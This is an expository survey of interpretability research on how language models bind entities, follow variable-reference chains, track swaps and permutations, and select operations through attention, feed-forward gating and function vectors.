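An average over all swaps can't distinguish a hypothesis that works half the time on every input from one that works perfectly on half of the inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by treating each input as a point and connecting two points if swapping the relevant activation between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. The hypothesis holds for a group of inputs if nearly every pair in the group is connected.

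They applied this to the positional hypothesis in Gemma-2-2B, using lists of ten groups and only questions the model answered correctly. Just 24% of all pairs were connected.

That number is the share of pairs for which two swaps both succeed, not the share of answers that position explains. If each swap worked independently about half the time, the result would also be about 24%. A hypothesis that held perfectly for 40% of inputs and never for the rest would connect only 16% of pairs.

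The well-connected inputs from the sorting were mostly questions about the first three groups or the last one, while the rest were mostly about groups four to nine. Because the method selects inputs for their success, a high score on those inputs would be weak evidence for the hypothesis. A better test is to predict which new inputs it will hold for. A classifier that used only the position of the queried group picked out new inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded and 81% of pairs were connected. Another classifier used the model's internal features, extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once). It reached 98% and 97%, so the simple positional account is nearly exact for the inputs it picked.

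### How many links a model can hold

These experiments concern what a model's pointers contain. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured instead how many links a model can use at once. A text assigns one-word tasks to K entities and then asks for the task of one of them. The capacity K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. In 11 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters N as

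K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

Doubling a model's size thus multiplies its capacity by about 1.8.

The formula explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, but Ravulapalli and Chadha found it after looking at the data, and the eleven models come from only four families. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, which includes 1, or simple proportionality. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out a twelfth model because its recall hadn't fallen halfway even with 64 pairs. Adding pairs also makes the text longer, so the fit doesn't separate the effect of the number of links from the effect of length.

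A coarser measure, the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall drops below the halfway point, is also available for larger models. It barely changes across the Pythia series, with values of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 it rises from 3 at half a billion parameters to 10 and then 24, the most the test could register, before falling to 16 at 7 billion. Size alone clearly doesn't explain the differences. Models from before 2023 had a median of 3 and newer ones a median of 16, which suggests that the training recipe matters. But the data on small models showed no detectable effect of recipe after accounting for size, though that comparison included only three newer models.

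The limit also depends on training, not only on the architecture. A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained directly on the task, learned to handle between three and four pairs, where the formula would predict 0.14. The two figures measure different things, and a capacity below one pair makes no sense, so the formula shouldn't be extrapolated that far. It describes the capacity small models gain from general training.

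In seven models, an item's place in the list helped predict which answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding how much the entities' vectors overlapped raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. These models did best on early items, and their accuracy did not recover at the end of the list as it did in the models tested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The filler between the list and the question might explain this difference.

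Filler also makes capacity harder to define. Adding 256 filler tokens lowered recall even for a single pair, by a median of about 14 percentage points. Capacity roughly halved when measured against recall without filler, but hardly changed when measured against the lowered single-pair recall.

Recall curves can't show what fails when a model reaches its limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple model in which an item survives with probability s and, if it survives, the network finds it with probability a. If it otherwise guesses with success rate b, total recall is

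p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Only the product of s and a affects recall, so a network that loses half its links would produce the same curve as one that keeps every link but finds only half of them.

### Can an intervention single out one algorithm?

Interventions give more information than recall, but they can still mislead, as they did with the positional account. The finding that models follow ordering IDs was correct for the two-character restaurant stories but did not hold in the middle of a list of 20.

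The texts in these studies are also very uniform. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results when they chose at random among 12 phrasings for each group, so the results don't depend on one exact sentence. But the vectors that redirected answers in plain lists worked much less often in Zhou's short paragraphs. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), a study of boxes whose contents change places, lists similar limits: alphabetically named boxes, one-token objects and a single swap. It adds that the circuit it found may leave out backup components.

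This uniformity is a bigger limitation than the small samples. All 80 swaps succeeded at one stage of the restaurant experiments, yet the true failure rate there could still be almost 4%. But testing a thousand more stories from the same template would not show whether the account holds for other kinds of text.

A deeper dispute concerns experiments that swap only a subspace of a vector, especially one found by searching for whatever produces the predicted answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called some of the results an "interpretability illusion". Their toy example is a network that outputs its input x through three hidden units:

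- The first unit holds x, but the output ignores it.
- The second always holds 0, and the output adds twice its value.
- The third holds x, and the output adds it once.

For an input of 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1. For an input of 5, they hold 5, 0 and 5. Suppose we take the first run and swap in the second run's value along the diagonal between the first two units. The units then hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the second run. But the swap didn't change the third unit, which alone determines the output in normal operation. Instead, it used the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally zero.

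Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label. The critics' test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether the effect survives. In the toy network, the third unit also fails this test. After this removal, swapping along its direction gives 1.8 rather than 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from real models weak. In the critics' experiment on GPT-2, swaps in the feed-forward layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpreted as a failure to find any relevant structure.

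The reply shows convincingly that the test is unreliable, but not that the diagonal describes how the toy network normally computes its output. Wu and colleagues are right that such pathways are real facts about a network's causal structure, but a claim about the algorithm a model runs on ordinary text needs more evidence than that.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a version of the problem that doesn't need a silent unit. They trained a linear map to find the "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. Swapping that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked. But the map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and another that shifts the answer by ten. Removing both directions only lowered addition accuracy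 from 99.1% to 98.8%, though the researchers acknowledge that other components might have compensated. They also trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred "is" or "are", a rule that no competent model of English would use.

*Parasite Features* proves that linear maps can find spurious variables if the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. The same is true of rotations under stricter conditions, although rotations alone did not find the carry variable in the addition task. These results matter because Sutter and colleagues had already proved that arbitrarily complex maps can find spurious variables, and restricting the map to linear functions had looked like a safeguard.

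This criticism applies less to the main evidence for the three pointers, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole vectors from real runs and didn't search for a subspace that gave the right answer. But copying a whole vector copies all the information in it, so the conclusion depends on having considered the right alternatives. The "mixed" answers fitted none of the three predictions, a sign that the list of alternatives was incomplete.

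More than one algorithm may also pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) checked this in small networks and found that more than one algorithm met current criteria, and that an algorithm could be assigned to more than one location in the network.

A finer test can sometimes separate the candidates. Li, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between words. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same output. They began with only the final answer as a variable and found a place in the network where 78% of swaps behaved as if the answer were stored there. Sorting the inputs split them by whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is C, so a place that stores only C looks as if it stores the answer. They then looked for "A and B" and found it at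 a different position, where swaps worked almost perfectly. Only the first formula has that intermediate result. But the method needed a specified task and a first hypothesis to refine, and its tests so far mostly involve one variable at a time.

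## Following chains of references and updating them

Suppose a program sets a = 5, b = a, c = b and so on up to h = g, and then asks for h. The answer is eight hops away, and each hop needs the result of the one before. If the network follows the chain from the query, one attention layer turns h into g, the next turns g into f, and the eighth returns 5. At one hop per layer, the network can't follow a chain with more hops than it has layers.

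### Pointer doubling

A network can do better because attention works at every position at once. Suppose each line starts with a pointer to the variable on its right-hand side. In each layer, every line goes to the line it points to and copies the pointer or number stored there:

| Line | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| b | a | 5 | 5 | 5 |
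| c | b | a | 5 | 5 |
| d | c | b | 5 | 5 |
| e | d | c | a | 5 |
| f | e | d | b | 5 |
| g | f | e | c | 5 |
| h | g | f | d | 5 |

The pointers span two hops after layer 1, four after layer 2 and eight after layer 3, when h's line holds the answer. From the same start, following the chain one hop at a time would take seven layers. For a chain of 1,000 hops, doubling takes ten layers. Doubling requires extra work because every line has to update its pointer, including lines irrelevant to the question. It works under a causal mask as long as each line refers only to earlier ones.

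Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that transformers can do this. Their task uses a string of letters. One hop takes a letter, finds its previous occurrence and moves to the letter that followed it, as an induction head does. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final a leads to b, and a second hop leads to c. For any number of hops k, they construct a transformer with a causal mask, one head per layer and vectors of constant size that needs only

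⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers

Eight hops therefore take five layers. The first two find the first link, and the other three double it.

The proof makes generous assumptions about everything except attention. Queries, keys, values and the feed-forward computation can be arbitrary functions that differ between positions, and the precision of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length. The theorem therefore shows that attention can move the necessary information within that many layers, but not that training finds the solution or that a feed-forward block of ordinary size can compute the functions.

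Sanford and colleagues also give a reason to think that no much shallower solution exists. Their argument relies on an unproved conjecture from distributed computing. It says that machines with small memories, to tell one ring of nodes from two rings half its size, need a number of communication rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. If the conjecture is true, a transformer needs a depth of order log k unless its total width grows about as fast as k. This result covers chains whose length grows as a power of the text length, up to its square root. Other designs do worse. A recurrent network needs at least k layers or a width of order N/k⁶, where N is the text length, and a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least k written tokens unless it is similarly wide. Several substitutes for attention that need less computation also lose the advantage, although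 *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes an approximate form that keeps it.

Training can find a solution similar to the construction. Sanford and colleagues trained small networks on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Four-layer networks managed up to four hops, five-layer networks up to eight, and six-layer networks all 16. The networks' attention maps closely matched the intermediate pointers in the construction. The limit also doubled with each extra layer, which is hard to explain if the networks were following one link at a time.

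### A small network that learns to run programs

A network with plenty of layers doesn't need to double when the chains are short. One example is the 12-layer network, with 37.8 million parameters, that Wu and colleagues trained on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the network must give. The programs have chains of one to four hops, in equal numbers. Every program also contains distractors, which are chains that are unrelated to the question or branch off from the right chain. Wu and colleagues made long distractors common so that the network couldn't succeed by picking the number at the end of the longest chain.

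The network learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps it learned only to answer with a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. In this second phase, the network mostly gave the number on the first line, or the number on the second line if that line had one. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program, and accuracy exceeded 90% when the answer was on line 1. In the third phase the network learned a general method, and by the end of training, at step 105,400, accuracy was over 99.9% at every chain length.

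To find the heads involved, Wu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a program that started from a different number. They used only programs whose answer came after line 2, where the early shortcuts fail. In the table, 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6.

| Stage | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
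| Transfer to the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The number itself moves from line to line, and each hop takes roughly one more layer. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the lines store their contents in the same format.

To find out how the network moves the number along the right chain, Wu and colleagues looked for separate parts of the residual stream that hold numbers and names. They trained classifiers to predict each from the vectors at the right-hand sides of the assignments, and so identified 10 directions for the number and 26 for the variable name. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions in 87.08%. The network therefore stores the name (the address) and the number (the payload) separately, at least approximately, and uses both. The previous section's objections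 to searched subspaces apply less to this result, because Wu and colleagues chose the directions for what they encode, not for producing the right answer after a swap.

The study doesn't explain how the early shortcut and the general method coexist. In programs of two to four hops with the answer on line 1, the number still reaches the final colon in the first layers. Swapping the colon's vector at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of such programs, even at the end of training. The general method overrides the shortcut when the two disagree, but tracing the number's route doesn't show what causes this.

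The other puzzle is that the network answers nearly all four-hop programs correctly, even though the traced signal disappears after the second assignment in the chain when the answer isn't on line 1. Perhaps the number travels by several routes at once, so changing one position has little effect. The network might also use another shortcut that nobody has identified. Patching several positions together could help decide between these explanations.

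### Chains in pretrained language models

Large language models trained on ordinary text follow much shorter chains than their depth would allow. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave thirteen base models programs with three chains, each starting from a word such as "apple". They measured the longest chain, in lines, on which a model preferred the right word to the other two at least 80% of the time. The results ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2 (the fractions come from interpolation). Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83.5% on three-line chains to 41.5% on five-line chains, where guessing gives 33%. Two OLMo-3 models, with 32 and 64 layers, both reached about 2.6 lines. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reached 4.0. All the models answered directly, without writing out steps.

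In Qwen3-8B, the word stays on its original line until about layer 32 of 36, whether the chain has one line or four. Before that, information about which chain each line belongs to passes from line to line, but only as far as the fourth line. The query token can follow one or two more pointers by itself. So Qwen moves a reference and fetches the word only at the end, much as in a lookback, whereas Wu and colleagues' network moves the number at every hop.

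Jin and colleagues then froze all the model's weights and trained a linear edit of the residual stream at the input to layer 14, using a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters). The edit has 65,537 parameters, under 0.01% of the model. On programs with two chains of 24 lines each, it raised accuracy from 15.5% to 99%, and an edit trained on longer programs reached 50 lines.

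The edit changes each token separately, so only the model's existing attention heads can carry information between lines. A linear probe could now identify which chain each line belonged to for the first 5 lines after layer 16 and for all 16 lines after layer 22. Over the same layers, the farthest back that any head attended within a line's own chain grew from two lines to seven. This progress is faster than one hop per layer but more gradual than doubling, because a line attends to several earlier lines at once instead of jumping two, four and eight lines. When Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to the line it refers to, in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of 6 to 12 lines fell to chance. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 made almost no difference.

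Such an edit could uncover an existing ability or teach a new one, and checkpoints of an OLMo model suggest that pretraining supplies most of what the edit needs. With the same procedure, the model could follow chains of 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 lines after 336 billion, while the unedited model stayed below two lines throughout. But each edit was trained on one format, and accuracy on 24-line chains fell to 76.5% when the two chains were interleaved. The result concerns what the frozen layers can do after a small edit, and is little evidence of what they do with ordinary text.

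Running the layers more than once also helps, but only with the edit. Ouro-1.4B, a looped model, passes its vectors through the same 24 layers four times. Without the edit, it followed about two lines and extra loops added almost nothing, but with the edit it followed 60 lines after four loops and at least 160 after eight.

The form of the text may also matter. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) tracked attention maps during the training of Pythia-1.4B and found that attention to the previous link developed later, and less fully, for assignments in code than for prose chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". The paper attributes this partly to the smaller share of code in the training data.

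### After a swap: rewrite the record or correct the pointer

So far each line has only added a link, but a line can also change existing links. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then R and S swap contents. A model can't overwrite its old record of the contents, but it could write a complete new one after the swap. Or it could keep the old record and apply the swap only when it is asked about Box R, by looking up the object originally listed with Box S.

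*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (June 2026) supports the second account. In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock went directly from the word's original position to the answer, without passing through an updated vector for Box R. The researchers also replaced the vector at the period after the swap sentence. If that vector held the whole new record, replacing it should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it mainly affected the answer about one. Replacing the vector at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for every box.

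Path patching then identified a circuit made up of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With only these heads working normally, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads, which is chance level with three objects to choose from.

To find out which heads act as the pointer, the researchers transferred attention patterns at the colon from one prompt to another. In the original prompt, the right answer was the second object, the sock. The other prompt had different objects and a different order of boxes, so its answer was the first object. Transferring the patterns of one group of middle heads raised the score (logit) of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control, the other prompt had a new object in the same place as the right answer, and that object's score rose by only 0.26. The increase of 6.79 is good evidence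 that these heads select a place. The control is less demanding than it looks, because attention weights don't encode the words themselves and the new object isn't in the original prompt.

The researchers also tested how the same group of heads matches queries to keys. They estimated the direction that separates one binding ID from another and added it to the query, the keys, or both. Changing only the query or only the keys should send attention to the wrong pair, while changing both should restore the match and leave attention where it was. The table shows the shift in attention toward the wrong pair, measured as a change in a log ratio.

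| Change | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys only | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

The evidence for matching IDs is strong in only one of the four models, Gemma2-9B, which behaves as predicted. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern much more weakly. In the Llama models, changing the query does almost nothing, and changing both the query and the keys doesn't cancel the effect of changing the keys. Either these models use the IDs differently, or an average difference is a poor estimate of how their queries encode an ID.

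### Removing things from boxes

Models still seem to apply updates only when they reach the question, even with more kinds of updates. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used seven boxes and instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last token predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box being asked about, but probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. If the model applied the updates one by one, the box's earlier contents would appear in earlier layers and its later contents in later ones, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues also looked for updated contents at the instructions and didn't find them.

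The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the original description. It uses partly different heads but passes the order of the objects through the same subspace. When an object is removed, the model instead marks it with a tag that makes it less likely as an answer. The tag that affects the output is on the object's name and isn't linked to a box. When Tang and colleagues erased this tag, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box's number had no such effect.

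In the standard test every object is unique, so a tag that doesn't specify a box never causes an error. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which such a tag should cause one. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
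| Remove the peach from one box, then put it in another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag repaired 59 to 74% of the errors in the first two cases. In the third it repaired only 24% for the smaller model, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. These predictions support the mechanism more strongly than the probes do, because an account fitted to the original texts correctly predicted mistakes on new ones. The larger model's 1% shows that it has another way to handle an object that comes back.

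### Long sequences of swaps

A model can apply a single swap when it reaches the question, but a hundred swaps form a long chain whose order matters. Researchers study this by giving a model a sequence of permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, and asking for the resulting arrangement after each one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes tracking any world with finitely many states as a problem of this general kind, with permutations of five objects as the standard hard case. A fixed number of layers is enough for three objects at any sequence length, but the depth required for five is thought to grow with the logarithm of the length.

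Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and found two algorithms in the trained models.

The first is an *associative scan*. Each position combines its own permutation with the one before it, then combines that pair with the preceding pair, and so on. After layer l, it holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ permutations. This is pointer doubling with permutations in place of pointers. It works because any grouping of the permutations gives the same result as long as their order stays the same.

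The second algorithm starts with *parity*, which is whether a permutation amounts to an odd or an even number of two-object swaps. To find the parity of the result, a network only has to count the odd permutations, in any order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and a scan then finds which of the remaining ones is correct.

To distinguish the algorithms, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first part of the sequence. In a scan, the part they have to restore gets exponentially longer with each layer, because the information moves toward the end in ever larger jumps. The trained models showed this pattern, and probes found the correct arrangement for exponentially longer sequences in deeper layers. Some models also had an early signal for parity and heads that attended to the odd permutations.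 No model showed the pattern of a step-by-step simulation. Li and colleagues point out that each algorithm must produce its pattern, but that finding the pattern doesn't prove a model uses the algorithm.

The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on text usually learned the plain scan, while those without pretraining usually learned the parity version. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Training on parity first made models more likely to learn the parity version. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the sequence length used in training, then failed abruptly. As sequences got longer, models that used parity kept getting the parity of the answer right after they had started getting the answer itself wrong, but they generally did worse on longer sequences than models that used the plain scan.

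These results differ from those on boxes, which showed no sign of combined updates. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects in each instruction makes it less necessary to combine the updates, since the model can retrieve the relevant ones later. Another difference is that Li and colleagues' models were trained directly on the task.

### Partial answers when tracking fails

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, examined what is left when a transformer loses track. Their standard network had four layers. Beyond a short initial stretch, it identified a class of possible results almost perfectly and guessed among the members. For all permutations of four or five objects, the classes are simply the odd and the even ones. The accuracy within the right class should then be one over the size of the class, and it was:

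| Permutations in the sequence | Possible results | Size of the class | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ones of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| All of four objects | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| All of five objects | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

A network can find these classes by counting, without regard to order. Zhang and Li prove that for sequences of at least three permutations, the counts determine the class but nothing finer, and that the best accuracy possible from counts alone approaches one over the class size as sequences get longer. Consistent with counting, shuffling the earlier permutations barely changed the networks' predictions. But a few transformers trained with other settings learned finer classes that depend on order.

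Even after five million training updates on permutations of four objects, a transformer tracked the arrangement exactly for only the first nine steps. Part of the difficulty is depth, since a scan that merges pairs can cover at most 16 permutations in four layers. Recurrent networks of the same size also went through stages of partial tracking, but many eventually learned to track the exact arrangement.

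Data is another limit. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers learn state tracking fairly efficiently for sequences of one fixed length but need far more data to cover several lengths, even when all of those lengths appear in training. A step-by-step rule would carry over between lengths, which suggests that transformers learn partly separate solutions. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) put the task into a more familiar form by writing the permutations as code that reassigns variables and sometimes prints them. Transformers still failed, while suitable linear recurrent networks succeeded.

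Writing the intermediate arrangements as tokens gets around the limit on depth, but it isn't guaranteed to work for sequences of every length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to track states this way, and that the length it can handle depends on the updates. If exactly one update leads from any state to any other, attention concentrates on the right step and the method extends to much longer sequences. With general permutations, several updates can move an object to the same place. The irrelevant updates then draw attention away from the right step, and the network can handle sequences only a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

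## How a transformer chooses between operations

A standard transformer can choose which of two results to use, but it can't skip computing the other, because every part of it runs on every token.

Other designs do skip computation. Besides mixture-of-experts models, these include early-exit models, which stop processing a token once a confidence score is high enough, and mixture-of-depths models, which give only some tokens the full computation of a layer. Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, tested a related design in a model with 157.5 million parameters. In some layers, a gate scores every token. The higher-scoring half go through the full feed-forward block, and the rest go through a block that uses much less computation. The trained model runs only the selected block for each token, but during training it runs both, because the gate learns from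 both outputs. Lin also tried training the gate directly on estimates of how much each token would benefit from the full block. This made the model's predictions worse, possibly because the estimates were calculated as if every later layer would run in full. As with mixture-of-experts models, the gate's selection needn't match any branch in the task.

### Two ways to branch in one forward pass

A feed-forward layer can choose between two numbers with the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let the condition c be 1 for x and 0 for y, and let both numbers lie between 0 and some bound M:

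output = ReLU(x − M(1 − c)) + ReLU(y − Mc)

With x = 3, y = 7 and M = 10, this gives:

| Condition | Unit for x | Unit for y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | ReLU(3 − 0) = 3 | ReLU(7 − 10) = 0 | 3 |
| c = 0 | ReLU(3 − 10) = 0 | ReLU(7 − 0) = 7 | 7 |

The condition pushes the unwanted number below zero, and ReLU sets it to zero. x, y and c must already be in the same token's vector, because a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. The numbers must also stay within the bound. If y were 12, the output for c = 1 would be 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 3.

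The condition must also be very close to 0 or 1. If c is 0.9 instead of 1, the output is 2 instead of 3. A larger M lets the network handle larger numbers but magnifies errors in the condition. With M = 100 and c = 0.9, both units give zero and the network loses the answer.

An attention head can branch by letting the condition change its query, which changes the token it reads from. Suppose x = 3 and y = 7 are stored at different earlier tokens, and setting the condition c to 1 gives x's token a score 5 higher than y's. Softmax then puts 99.3% of the weight on x's token, and the head reads about 3.03. If the condition's signal is 10% weaker, the gap shrinks to 4.5 and the head still reads about 3.04. This kind of branch therefore tolerates a noisy condition well, although the result always includes a little of the other value.

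Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, found branching by attention in a trained two-layer, attention-only network with two heads per layer. Each entry in its input had an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), one of two registers, and a symbol. For each entry, the network had to output whether the symbol matched the one last stored in that register. The first layer gathered the parts of each entry at one position, and the second layer attended to the entry that had last stored a symbol in the same register.

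The researchers used path patching to change the register only in the second layer's query. Attention moved to the entry for the other register, and the answer changed to match in every case. They also changed "store" to "ignore" in an earlier entry and passed only that entry's new keys to the second layer. Attention left the entry in every case. A condition can therefore act through the query, by selecting which entry is read, or through the key, by preventing an entry from being read.

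Some networks do well on this task without learning this method. Of 20 more networks trained from different random starts, five reached 100% accuracy. The other 15 reached at least 94%, but many failed the patching tests, scoring as low as 49%.

The network makes the same comparison whichever symbol it reads, so the condition here selects data rather than an operation, as it does in the visibility lookback.

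### Function vectors

When a language model is given antonym examples such as "hot: cold", it continues "big:" with "small". When the examples are translations into French, it continues "big:" with "grand", so the examples must select the operation.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the internal signal that carries this choice. Their method has four steps:

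1. Run the model on many prompts that show examples of one task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. In these shuffled runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for many tasks, keep the heads with the largest average effect, and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

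The sum is the task's *function vector*. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it came from 10 of 448 heads. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of other prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals of countries and translation into French. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

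| Model | Question alone | Question with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence of the form "The word X means", it produced the antonym of X 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

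This experiment changes the operation and keeps the operand fixed, as a test of branching must. The vector can't contain the answer, because the same antonym vector produces different answers for different words. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the set of possible outputs, but a vector rebuilt from this information alone didn't reproduce the effect, so a function vector does more than make a certain type of word likelier. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the layers in between carry out the operation. The researchers compare a function vector to a program's reference to one of its own functions. They also tested composition by adding together the vectors of different tasks.

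### What carries a function vector

Later work makes the comparison with a function reference look less exact. A program uses the same reference wherever it calls a function, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from different prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Other heads encode the concept more consistently across formats, but they aren't the heads that drive task performance. These findings are compatible with the success of function vectors in new sentences, because a vector from one format can trigger an operation in another even if the model would normally produce a different vector there.

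The signal also seems to be local to certain tokens. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens of prompts with eight examples, and those that worked came mostly from the colons just before the answers. In the same study, function vectors didn't work on questions without examples in Gemma 3 models. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled examples, which restored most of the accuracy in 11 of their 12 models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

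Some of the heads that respond to the examples shift the output away from the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth pair. In one version, the hidden rule was to label a pair A if its sum was over 7 and B otherwise. Wang selected heads whose output depended on the labels and sorted them into *writers*, which raised the probability of the right label relative to the wrong one, and *cancellers*, which lowered it.

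On new prompts, removing the cancellers increased accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. Removing the writers reduced it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In Pythia-410M, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the right label's advantage by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left the advantage unchanged, so ablating all these heads together would not have revealed either effect.

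Pythia-410M was right only 54.6% of the time on these prompts, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%, so the cancellers may reflect a poorly learned task more than how function vectors work in general. But they aren't simply faulty heads, because one group of them supported the right answers when Wang moved it to the antonym task.

### Choosing the rule that fits the examples

A function vector encodes which operation the examples selected, but not how they selected it. Small networks trained on simple sequences show more of how this selection works. In the sequence a, m, b, n, c, o, each letter from b onward follows alphabetically from the letter two places back, so the next letter is d. If each letter followed from the one just before it, the next would be p. A network can choose between these rules by checking them against the earlier letters, where only the first rule holds.

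D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, trained networks on a random version of this problem. Each symbol depended on the one k places back, with the same transition probabilities in every sequence, but k, the *lag*, varied between sequences. They also worked out by hand how three layers of attention can find the lag:

1. At each position, the first layer attends to the symbols at all the possible lags, in proportion to how well each one predicts the current symbol.
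2. The second layer averages these proportions over the sequence, separately for each lag.
3. The third layer attends to the symbol at the lag with the highest average and copies it. The output layer then turns this symbol into a prediction.

If p̄ₖ is the average for lag k, the third layer gives that lag the weight

wₖ = exp(β p̄ₖ) / Σₘ exp(β p̄ₘ)

where β sets how decisive the choice is. Suppose the averages for three lags are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. With β = 100, the value in the hand-built network, the first lag gets more than 99.9% of the weight. An ordinary induction head always applies the same matching rule, whereas here the evidence in the sequence determines which rule the last head applies.

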